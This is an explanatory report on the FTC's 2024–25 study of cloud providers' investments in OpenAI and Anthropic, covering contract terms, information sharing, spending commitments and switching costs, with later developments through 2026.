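# The FTC's 2024–25 inquiry into AI investments and cloud partnerships

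## What the FTC asked, and what its evidence can show

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of the two US agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. On 25 January 2024 it announced that it had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In each partnership a cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet, had invested heavily in a company that trains large AI models, and that company had promised to spend billions of dollars on its investor's cloud. Staff in the FTC's Office of Technology reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They chose the three partnerships because, according to press reports, these were the largest of their kind.

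### Three partnerships across four layers

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, makes a rival called Claude. As of the staff report, both had relied entirely on cloud providers for the large-scale computing their models need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

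FTC staff described the industry as a stack of four layers, with chips at the bottom. Developers use specialised chips to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. Nvidia and AMD sell these chips on the open market. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also design their own, but developers can use those only by renting time in the designer's cloud.

The second layer is the cloud, which consists of data centres with the chips, networks, cooling and power to run them. Few companies can afford to build it. Microsoft reported $19 billion of capital spending for one quarter in mid-2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI, and Alphabet reported $13 billion for a quarter in the same year.

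Data and models form the third layer. A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, images or other material, then adjusts it with smaller datasets, often people's rankings of the model's answers. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, and let the public download it. None of the five companies under study let the public download its flagship models, so customers could use them only through the companies' own products and services or a partner's.

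Applications, the top layer, are the products people use, such as chatbots, image generators, and AI features in search engines and office software. Many businesses build applications without training their own models. They can get models through a model marketplace, a cloud service that offers models from many developers (staff use the term "model-as-a-service"). The delivery company DoorDash, for example, runs a voice assistant on models it gets through Amazon's marketplace, Bedrock.

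The table sets out where each cloud provider stood when staff wrote, with the investment totals that they compiled from public sources.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Publicly reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Own AI chips | Maia 100 | Trainium, Inferentia | Tensor Processing Units |
| Cloud | Azure | Amazon Web Services | Google Cloud Platform |
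| Own models | Phi | Titan, Nova | Gemini |
| Model marketplace | Azure AI Model Catalog | Bedrock | Vertex AI |
| Example of an application | Copilot | Shopping chatbot | AI Overviews in search |

Amazon's column shows how one company can hold four positions towards the same developer. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic does well anywhere. It also supplies Anthropic with computing, and gains more when Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's servers than on someone else's. It distributes Claude through Bedrock, in competition with Anthropic's own sales channel, and offers its own Titan models there as alternatives to Claude. These interests sometimes conflict, and the contracts between the two companies help determine which prevail.

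In a blog post on the day of the report's release, the FTC's technology staff referred to the cloud providers' "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant". They also recalled warnings from the agency's public events in 2023 and 2024. A law professor at Vanderbilt University had argued that vertically integrated cloud providers could incorporate other firms' new ideas into their own products, reducing innovation in models and applications. A reporter had relayed a start-up's complaint that OpenAI, backed by $13 billion, was now pursuing the start-up's idea. Neither remark is evidence about the contracts, and staff did not treat the combination of roles as harmful in itself. They noted that a partnership can be preferable to a merger, but that some agreements between companies are anticompetitive.

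### What was public, and what was missing

The investment figures came from company statements and press reports, not from the documents the FTC compelled the companies to produce. They total $24.3 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft Face FTC Inquiry on AI Partners* (2024), published the day the inquiry began, gave a total of more than $19 billion.

The three figures do not all measure the same thing. Microsoft's includes $13 billion of "total funding commitments", which the company first disclosed in its filing for the quarter to September 2024, as GeekWire reported. The other $750 million comes from press reports of a funding round that October. Microsoft had not yet paid all of the $13 billion. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes a filing from a year later that gives the amount funded as $11.6 billion. Google's $2.55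 billion combines $550 million already invested with an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion more. Amazon's $8 billion consists of two $4 billion investments, the second announced in November 2024.

The staff report's figures also went out of date quickly. Ten days after it came out, THE Journal's *Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (2025) reported a further $1 billion from Google. Court filings that surfaced in March 2025 put Google's total investment above $3 billion and its stake at 14 percent, which Data Center Dynamics noted had been secret until then. Amazon had still not disclosed the size of its stake in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) gave estimates in the mid-to-high teens, in percentage terms, and a value of roughly $135 billion to $160 billion.

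The money in these deals was better known than the other terms. Reporters had established in 2023 that the partners also exchanged substantial things other than cash, but nobody outside the companies knew the full extent. FTC staff wrote that press releases and marketing had left them unsure about the details of these exchanges and how the partnerships might affect the wider market. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the agency was examining whether such ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*). The agency needed the contracts to determine this.

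### How a Section 6(b) study works

The FTC can demand this information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. The section, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets the Commission require companies to file reports or written answers to specific questions about their organisation, business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. The Commission may require those answers under oath.

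The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue these orders, and each company had 45 days from receipt to respond. A company can petition the Commission to limit or quash an order. If a company ignores one, the FTC can ask a court to compel an answer, and the company owes a penalty for each day of noncompliance once the FTC has served a notice of default and a thirty-day grace period has ended (FTC, 2025).

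The Commission can conduct a 6(b) study simply to understand how an industry works, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Early coverage obscured this. O'Brien wrote of enforcers "opening an investigation", and Bloomberg Law called the orders subpoenas, which are a separate tool the FTC uses to gather testimony and existing documents when it is looking into possible violations. The FTC had studied technology companies this way before, in a 2021 study of 616 acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had completed without having to notify the antitrust agencies in advance. A 6(b) study can still have consequences for the companies involved, and when the FTC announced the AI orders, it said that the findings could inform its future actions.

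In Appendix A of the report, staff reproduced the five requests. Each company had to provide:

1. All agreements behind the investment or partnership, including term sheets and side letters, with an explanation of every strategic reason for the deal that its officers, directors or employees had discussed.
2. Evidence of its influence over its partner. This covered decisions about products, prices, access and staff, the dates and subjects of regular meetings, and any governance rights, such as board seats, that it held or could exercise.
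3. Every analysis for senior management of the deal's likely impact on competition, on other companies, and on its own market position and plans.
4. Senior management's documents since 1 January 2022 about exclusivity, privileged access and limits on the partner's freedom to set prices or terms. This request also took in competition in cloud computing and generative AI, and the company's willingness to supply others.
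5. Everything it had given to other governments, including foreign ones, in related inquiries.

The last request was useful because other authorities were already looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had invited comments on it in December 2023, and the European Commission was considering whether it could review Microsoft's investment under EU merger rules.

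Companies kept supplying information through September 2024, well past the first deadline. Staff then added public material up to January 2025, and the FTC (2025) released their report on 17 January. All of the report's information about the last months of 2024, including Amazon's second $4 billion investment, therefore comes from public sources.

Section 6(f) lets the Commission publish information it has collected when doing so serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information. Under Section 21 of the same Act, if the Commission concludes that a document a company marked confidential is not in fact confidential, it must give the company at least ten days' notice before disclosing it, and the company can go to court to stop the release. According to FTC guidance, this notice rule covers material that companies submit for a study. The Commission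 may still publish a study's results if it does not reveal the protected information.

### How far the documents reach

A signed contract is good evidence that a right exists but weaker evidence that anyone has used it, and staff noted that companies had exercised some of their rights much more than others. Internal documents are good evidence of what managers wanted or feared at the time. The study had much less evidence about effects on competition, because all of the compelled evidence came from the five companies that had made the deals. Staff did not order documents from rival developers, smaller cloud providers or business customers, and they acknowledged that assessing competitive effects would require information from companies outside the study.

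Staff also did not define a market, which is the usual first step in an antitrust case. Defining a market means deciding which products compete with one another, so that a company's share can be measured. Staff explained in a footnote that they used the word "market" in its everyday sense. They described the report as neither a formal legal analysis nor an economic one, and did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally. They also cautioned against assuming that the same terms appear in other deals between cloud providers and developers. The report gave the views of staff and not necessarily those of the Commission, whose members disagreed about it. When staff discussed possible consequences, such as the effect of cloud spending commitments on a developer's freedom to change supplier, they wrote of "areas to watch" and of what the partnerships "could" or "might" do.

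The confidentiality rules also limit what readers can learn. Staff blacked out names, figures and sometimes whole passages, and aggregated or anonymised much of what was left. One cloud provider wrote that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained" by the amount of computing available for training, but readers cannot tell whether the provider was Microsoft, Amazon or Google. In another quotation, about large customers hoarding scarce chips, staff removed the size of a discount and the product it applied to.

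Contract terms are even harder to attribute to a particular partnership. The report repeatedly uses the phrase "at least one partnership", which could mean any one, any two or all three of the partnerships. Many headings begin "The partnerships provide" or "The partnerships include", but staff warned in a footnote that each term may not apply to each partnership. Readers also can't safely combine findings into a picture of one deal, because two terms that each appear in "at least one" partnership may come from different contracts. When staff did name a company, they were generally relying on public information, such as OpenAI's announcement that Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider.

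Anthropic is a party to two of the three deals, so any term that staff found in "multiple partnerships" must appear in at least one of Anthropic's. The phrase doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed to that term.

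## What the cloud providers gained: equity, revenue, influence and information

Each cloud provider stood to profit if its partner did well, but they held different kinds of interest. Microsoft had a right to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion at the time of the FTC staff report, about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed. Staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports. Such shares gain value as the company does, but their owners cannot vote for directors.

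Revenue sharing gave providers income even while their partners were losing money. Press reports had described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, and internal documents confirmed it in more than one, though FTC staff redacted how it worked. According to the press reports, the shared revenue included sales through a developer's own application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software use a model directly.

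Suppose a developer owed its cloud partner 20 percent of its API revenue (a hypothetical rate). If a customer bypassed the partner's marketplace and paid the developer $100, the partner would still receive $20, even if running the model cost the developer more than the remaining $80. The partner would also earn money from the computing used to serve that customer.

At least some of the five companies recognised internally that a cloud provider might one day acquire its partner outright, while others appeared less receptive to the idea in their documents. These discussions are weak evidence of a plan to merge, but they suggest that some managers saw a minority investment as a possible step towards full ownership, which would normally bring a merger review.

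### Consultation rights and board seats

A provider without voting rights can still influence a developer through its contract. In at least one partnership, the provider's executives could consult with or advise the developer. At least one partnership also gave the provider advance notice of important decisions, which gave it a chance to object or prepare. FTC staff thought such rights could give providers influence, but did not report any case in which a developer changed a decision because of them.

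Microsoft publicly held an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let its representative follow the board's discussions but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024 under antitrust scrutiny. A company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that there would be regular meetings for stakeholders.

Microsoft and OpenAI had also shared a director, Reid Hoffman, for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Directors take part in decisions on strategy and budgets, so Hoffman had a fuller role than an observer.

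### How a parity clause affects a new model

At least one contract effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those it sold through its own API. If the developer finished a new model on 1 March and the partner needed until 15 March to make it available in its marketplace, the clause would prevent the developer from selling the model directly during those two weeks and winning customers who wanted it at once.

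The clause also covers quality, so the developer cannot put an older model in the marketplace and reserve a substantially better one for its direct customers. FTC staff described the clause as stopping the developer from favouring its own channel, and mentioned no restriction on favouring the partner's.

One provider had sought much more than this. Its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers. It also wanted equal features, prices and marketing, and equal pay for the developer's salespeople whichever channel a sale came through. The document records these requests but does not show how much the developer accepted.

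Parity benefits businesses that already use the partner's cloud, since they get new models without delay and without a separate supplier. But the developer loses two of the best ways to attract customers to its own service, where it keeps the customer relationship and avoids the marketplace's fee.

### What the providers could see

Models and research were the most valuable things the developers shared. Multiple partnerships gave the provider access to some of the developer's core technology, and some let the provider test it or sell products based on it. Providers could get model specifications, development methods, and testing and deployment processes. Early in one partnership, the provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Such insights can be very valuable if they make pretraining, a model's initial training, more efficient.

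Providers differed over what to do with this access. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In another document, executives agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when their company had already invested in a developer. The first approach could eventually give customers another strong model, while the second could leave them with less choice even if the provider copied nothing from the developer.

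Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft also had the people, computing and data to do so. He was speaking days after OpenAI's board dismissed its own chief executive.

At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who could join the partner's teams, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. Another document described interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster inference, better fine-tuning and new model designs.

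The providers also received commercial information about their partners. At least one could see how many customers used its partner's own API, and received weekly revenue trends and news about customers. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information, and one company's board saw forecasts of its partner's revenue. A cloud provider knows what it sells through its own marketplace because it bills the customers, but it would not normally know how a supplier's direct sales were going.

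Cloud providers also learned about developers' plans for computing. One provider likened its partnership to a crystal ball that showed what AI infrastructure would need over several years. That helps a company decide where to build data centres and how to design its chips and networks, decisions it must make long before demand arrives. The provider also expected the knowledge to help it win against tough competition.

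At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. This technique, often called distillation, trains one model to produce answers similar to those of a stronger one. The provider wrote that the data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. At least one developer also sought or planned to seek training data from its partner's products.

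The partners also worked together on chips. Anthropic said publicly that it was working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, on future generations of Trainium, and OpenAI tested and helped refine Microsoft's Maia. Chip designers learn from such work which operations slow down the largest models. One participant estimated that the joint work had improved the performance of the provider's chips relative to their price. At least one provider also wanted to ensure that a major developer was not training its models solely on a competitor's chips.

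The last source of information, usage data from model marketplaces, did not depend on a partnership. A company that runs a marketplace can see which models its customers choose, how heavily they use them, and how demand varies with a model's size, speed and price. It can see this for every developer's models on the platform, and Microsoft said in 2024 that its catalogue held nearly 1,700 models. At least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of other companies' models and used the comparison to make business decisions. FTC staff left open whether providers were using such data to decide which models to build themselves.

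### From access to competitive harm

FTC staff were concerned that the providers could use the information they gained to build products that competed with their partners' own. This would harm competition only if a provider received information that others lacked, used it in a rival product, and customers ended up worse off, for example because developers invested less in research that a partner could copy.

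The evidence that AI developers disclosed information to their cloud providers is strong. The FTC had contracts that required some of the disclosures and internal records of others. It is less certain how far the information went beyond what an ordinary large customer would tell its supplier, because staff had no documents from other cloud providers for comparison.

On the second point, besides the plan to train on a partner's outputs, one provider wrote that waiting for its own models to mature would risk leaving it out of important technical work, while a partnership could help it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". A company in the study also described the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. FTC staff did not identify the company, so the remark could be a developer's fear or a provider's own assessment.

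The partners also saw each other as rivals. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. But staff did not trace a particular piece of information from a developer into a provider's finished product. That would require records showing who received the information and what they then built. It would also require checking whether the developer had permitted the use, since a developer may have agreed to license its technology, perhaps in return for money or computing it badly needed.

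There is no proof that a provider harms competition by learning from its partner. Doing so might discourage research, or it might lead to a cheaper model that customers prefer. The effect depends partly on whether the developer had realistic alternatives when it signed and whether other developers could get similar help.

### What the developers received in return

Some of the same arrangements helped the developers. Large businesses often buy software through a cloud provider they already use, and developers wanted to reach those customers. One company in the study reported that a developer intended to prioritize cloud marketplaces over its own direct service. Providers also put their partners' models into existing products. Microsoft used OpenAI's models in Bing and its office software, and Amazon reportedly chose Claude for a new version of its Alexa voice assistant.

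Cloud marketplaces later became a major sales channel for Anthropic. They brought in 11 percent of its revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) put the share at 48 percent for the first half of 2026, but it was 44 percent over the first nine months, so it must have fallen noticeably in the third quarter. The marketplaces bill the customers and pass the money to Anthropic after deducting fees. Anthropic thus came to rely on companies that sell competing models.

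Engineering support had more immediate value. Developers met regularly with their providers to resolve problems blocking their work, and got help with the failures that occur when a model runs across many machines. An ordinary customer might pay extra for that level of service. Embedded engineers could be useful to both sides, since someone who fixes a partner's training system also learns how it works.

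Developers could also expect chips better suited to their models. When Microsoft introduced its Maia chip, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work on it would make it possible to train more capable models and make them cheaper for customers. Altman had an interest in the chip's success, but better and cheaper chips would benefit anyone who rented them from Microsoft, including OpenAI's competitors.

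### Ownership and rights in late 2026

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 replaced Microsoft's capped right to profits with ordinary shares. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The companies announced that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the new corporation, a stake worth about $135 billion. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Revenue sharing was to continue until the panel made that finding.

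The companies have revised their agreement since then, so some of those end dates may have changed. Malik (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. The staff's concern about information was based on Microsoft's access, which the loss of exclusivity does not in itself end.

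Microsoft's annual filing showed $24.1 billion of revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then brought in about $10 billion in a single quarter, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The annual figure combines revenue-sharing payments with other income, so it does not show how much Microsoft earned from growth in OpenAI's sales alone.

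Amazon and Google can own a large part of Anthropic without being able to choose who runs it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as the company prepared to sell shares on the stock market, describes Class N shares, which are held mainly by "strategic business partners". They carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no votes, and they usually become voting shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect most of the board.

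EconoTimes reported that the prospectus projected stakes of 14.7 percent for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google after the sale. Google's figure included a purchase of about $10 billion in new shares. If that purchase would take Google over an agreed ownership threshold, Google receives fewer shares and puts the rest into a note, a form of debt. The final percentages probably differ a little from the projections, which assumed a price of $74 a share and a smaller offering than the actual one. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed at $83 a share, with 1.127 billion shares sold.

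Contracts filed with the registration statement show some of the conditions attached to the providers' money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that some of Amazon's money also depends on milestones. Rijo also reported a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake, which is hard to reconcile with the projected 14.7 percent unless the cap covers only some of its shares. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, the measures of computing capacity behind Amazon's funding and several of the prices at which funding converts into shares, which leaves investors with much the same difficulty as readers of the staff report.

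The partnerships are also less separate than they were in 2024. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and owns about 5 percent of it, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by EconoTimes, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon and Microsoft now each have a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If either also receives confidential information from both developers, it could compare the plans of two direct rivals. No provider was in that position in the partnerships the FTC studied.

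## Cloud spending commitments, access to computing and switching costs

AI developers spent part of the money that cloud providers invested in them on those providers' computing services, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Because a developer spends a sum comparable to the investment on the provider's cloud, the provider in effect supplies much of its investment as computing rather than cash. Developers could spend the money on training, fine-tuning, inference or storage.

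FTC staff relied on press reports to put Anthropic's cloud spending commitments at a minimum of $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. They could describe OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft only as "billions". The Amazon figure leaves out any commitment that came with Amazon's second $4 billion investment in Anthropic.

### What a $4 billion investment costs

Anthropic's September 2023 contract required it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Suppose, for illustration, that Amazon spends 60 cents on chips, power, buildings and staff for every dollar of computing it sells. Amazon would then pay $4 billion for its stake and $2.4 billion to serve Anthropic, and collect $4 billion in cloud revenue, for a net outlay of $2.4 billion. If serving Anthropic cost 80 cents on the dollar, the net outlay would be $3.2 billion.

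Google reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud services. Anthropic therefore needed at least $450 million from customers or other investors to meet its commitment. If each dollar of cloud services again cost Google 60 cents to provide, Google's net outlay would be no more than $1.35 billion.

These sums leave out other uses of the provider's servers. If another customer would have paid full price for the same capacity, serving Anthropic costs Amazon $4 billion in lost sales, and the saving disappears. It also disappears if Anthropic would have bought the computing from Amazon anyway. Circular spending makes an investment cheaper only to the extent that it brings the provider business it would not otherwise have had.

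In internal documents, FTC staff found signs that more than one company saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked. One provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment. At least one provider said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and that different teams had handled them. Both accounts could be accurate, since senior executives can weigh two deals together even when separate teams negotiate them.

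Later deals linked investment to computing more plainly. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in a deal that came with a $30 billion Azure commitment, according to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion of further financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

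One provider also wrote that it expected to recover its capital spending even if its partner ran out of money, because it could "resell to others or consume internally" the capacity it had built. That fallback is sound while computing is scarce, but a developer is most likely to default when demand for AI falls, and other customers would probably want less computing then too.

### Discounts and the shortage of chips

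The developers got computing at a discount, in some cases a much larger one than some that cloud providers advertised. But FTC staff had not asked what other big customers paid under private contracts, so they could not say whether the developers got special treatment. The public figures that staff gave for comparison vary widely. Google advertised about 56 percent off some chip rentals for customers who committed for three years, while an industry guide called 6 percent reasonable for a customer spending $1 million a year with Amazon. A developer that commits billions would expect better terms than that Amazon customer, even if its cloud provider had not invested in it.

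OpenAI also got a supercomputer built exclusively for it. Microsoft announced the machine in 2020 and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly known. One company in the study believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get the computing power to do so.

Other developers were struggling to get chips. In 2023 one provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing but could not sign long contracts. Staff also cited a press report of months-long waits, which quoted one developer as saying it was "literally not possible to get access" without an existing contract or advance payment. Staff placed this shortage in late 2023, but the article dates from April 2023, five months before Amazon and Anthropic announced their partnership.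 That deal therefore can't have caused the shortage, although large commitments may have prolonged it.

Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in the second half of 2024 that they were short of AI capacity. The shortage persisted in June 2026, when Microsoft turned to Amazon for extra capacity for its code-hosting service GitHub (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*).

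### Foreclosure in both directions

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or customers they need to compete. A cloud provider could do this by supplying chips to its partner, an AI developer, but not to the partner's competitors. The provider would normally lose the profit on the refused sale. But if it owns part of its partner and takes a share of the partner's revenue, it recovers some of that loss whenever a rival's customers switch to the partner. A chip shortage reduces the loss further, because the provider can sell the same chips to someone else.

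The 2023 documents fit this account, but a chip shortage is a simpler explanation that also fits. A provider with too few chips has good reason to prefer customers who sign long contracts, whether or not it owns shares in them. Staff reported no case in which a provider refused a developer to protect its partner.

A developer's spending commitments could also shut out rival cloud companies. If OpenAI or Anthropic has to spend most of its budget with its investor, a smaller cloud company loses the chance to win one of the few customers large enough to justify a new data centre. With fewer large cloud companies, all developers would have a harder time finding computing, including those with no partnership.

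Staff said whether either kind of foreclosure raised competition concerns would depend on the available substitutes, how much the product mattered to competition, and conditions among cloud providers and developers. It could also depend on whether a partnership helped the two companies coordinate their products. The study produced little evidence on these factors.

They raised a similar question about skilled people. One company wrote that the "talent bar" was "exceptionally high", and another that progress at the frontier depended mainly on money and computing but also strongly on talent. Staff's examples of talent moving to the cloud providers came from other deals, in which people changed employers rather than going on loan to a partner. In 2024 the heads of the start-ups Inflection, Character.ai and Adept took senior jobs at Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively, under agreements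 that reportedly included licences to the start-ups' technology.

### The cost of changing clouds

Spending commitments are the most obvious contractual barrier to changing clouds. A developer that has promised to spend $4 billion with one provider may have to pay twice if it moves its work elsewhere. It may also lose the provider's future investment. Exclusivity terms bar the developer from using other clouds at all. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023.

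FTC staff suspected that developers had accepted longer commitments than they would have chosen, because the computing came in a package with money they needed. It was unclear whether developers could have got the computing or the money without the other terms. Staff thought the package could turn developers into long-term customers. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson criticised this prediction and several others.

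Cloud companies may also charge egress fees for moving data out of their systems, and AI developers store large amounts of data. Staff had no figures for what this would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. A blog post by the FTC's technology staff, published the same day as the report, listed the effects of egress fees among the questions still to explore.

The technical barriers to switching clouds depend on the chip. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a platform that works only with Nvidia hardware. Many clouds rent out Nvidia chips, so these developers can change clouds and keep much of their code. Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, which Amazon offered only through its own cloud. A developer that leaves Amazon after building on Trainium therefore has to change chips and rewrite the software that communicates with them.

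The only estimate of how long such a move takes is poor. In July 2019 Microsoft said that OpenAI would move its services to Azure. FTC staff found a change to OpenAI's public code dated 2 December 2020 with the message "move to azure", and concluded that the migration was still going on "17 months later". The interval is closer to sixteen and a half months. The larger problem is that the message concerns the public code for GPT-2, by then an old model, and a company may update old code long after it has moved the systems it depends on. Microsoft had already announced OpenAI's Azure supercomputer in May 2020, so the most demanding work could have moved well before December. OpenAI also had a new investor's help in leaving its earlier arrangements, so its move is weak evidence of what leaving Azure would cost.

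### OpenAI after exclusivity

Microsoft began to loosen its exclusivity on 21 January 2025, four days after staff published their report. It kept a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, but announced that OpenAI could get that capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in the October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, though later revisions may have changed that sum. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal for computing on Amazon's cloud.

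Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through the cloud until 27 April 2026, according to *死对头牵手！GPT住进Gemini家，OpenAI半年集齐三大云* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The models reached Amazon's Bedrock the next day. In October they became available on Google Cloud, at first to a limited group of business customers, which put them on all three major US clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Microsoft is still OpenAI's main cloud partner, and OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure.

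Amazon's cloud is to be the only outside cloud for a programme called OpenAI Frontier, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*, a report on Amazon's investment for the Russian site iXBT. Like Microsoft in 2019, Amazon has combined a large investment with an exclusive cloud role, but its exclusivity covers one programme rather than all of OpenAI's work.

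In 2025, Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its services) and nearly half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Those payments may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as charges for computing. They also predate OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock and Google Cloud, so the proportion may since have fallen.

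### Anthropic's commitments in late 2026

Anthropic spread its work across several suppliers earlier than OpenAI did, and its commitments have grown greatly. The registration statement for its share sale lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes three cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity. An amended version of 2 November 2026 puts the total at $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The table combines those figures with other large agreements that *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (每经网, 2026) listed from the October version.

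| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five years | Lease of equipment for computing on Google's chips |
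| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | To 2033 | Charges begin as Anthropic accepts capacity |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | To 2034 | Charges begin as Anthropic accepts capacity |
| AMD | More than $20 billion if Anthropic buys everything | First capacity in 2027 | Supply of hardware |

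The amounts cannot simply be added together, because some are minimums and others are maximums. Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion also excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion it expects to pay for more computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

inter.capital's *meet the father of claude* describes Anthropic's earlier agreements covering Amazon's Trainium, Google's Tensor Processing Units and Nvidia chips. AMD will add a fourth family, with up to 2 gigawatts of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). The commitments are only a rough guide to where Anthropic does its computing today, since much of the capacity does not exist yet. Nscale's share, for instance, is to come from a planned campus in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* (Hsiao, 2026).

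The tie between Google's chips and its cloud, one of the technical barriers that staff described, has weakened. Anthropic now leases equipment from Broadcom to get computing on TPUs, and Google is only one of the suppliers of the additional TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic can therefore use TPUs with less reliance on Google's cloud, though it still depends on Google's chip designs.

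The contractual barriers to switching have grown. Anthropic has committed to spending an average of at least $11 billion a year with Amazon over ten years, up from $0.8 billion a year over five years in the 2023 contract. If it bought only $70 billion of computing from Amazon in that time, it would owe up to another $40 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner found that Anthropic can end its agreement with Google, Amazon or Microsoft as a whole only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

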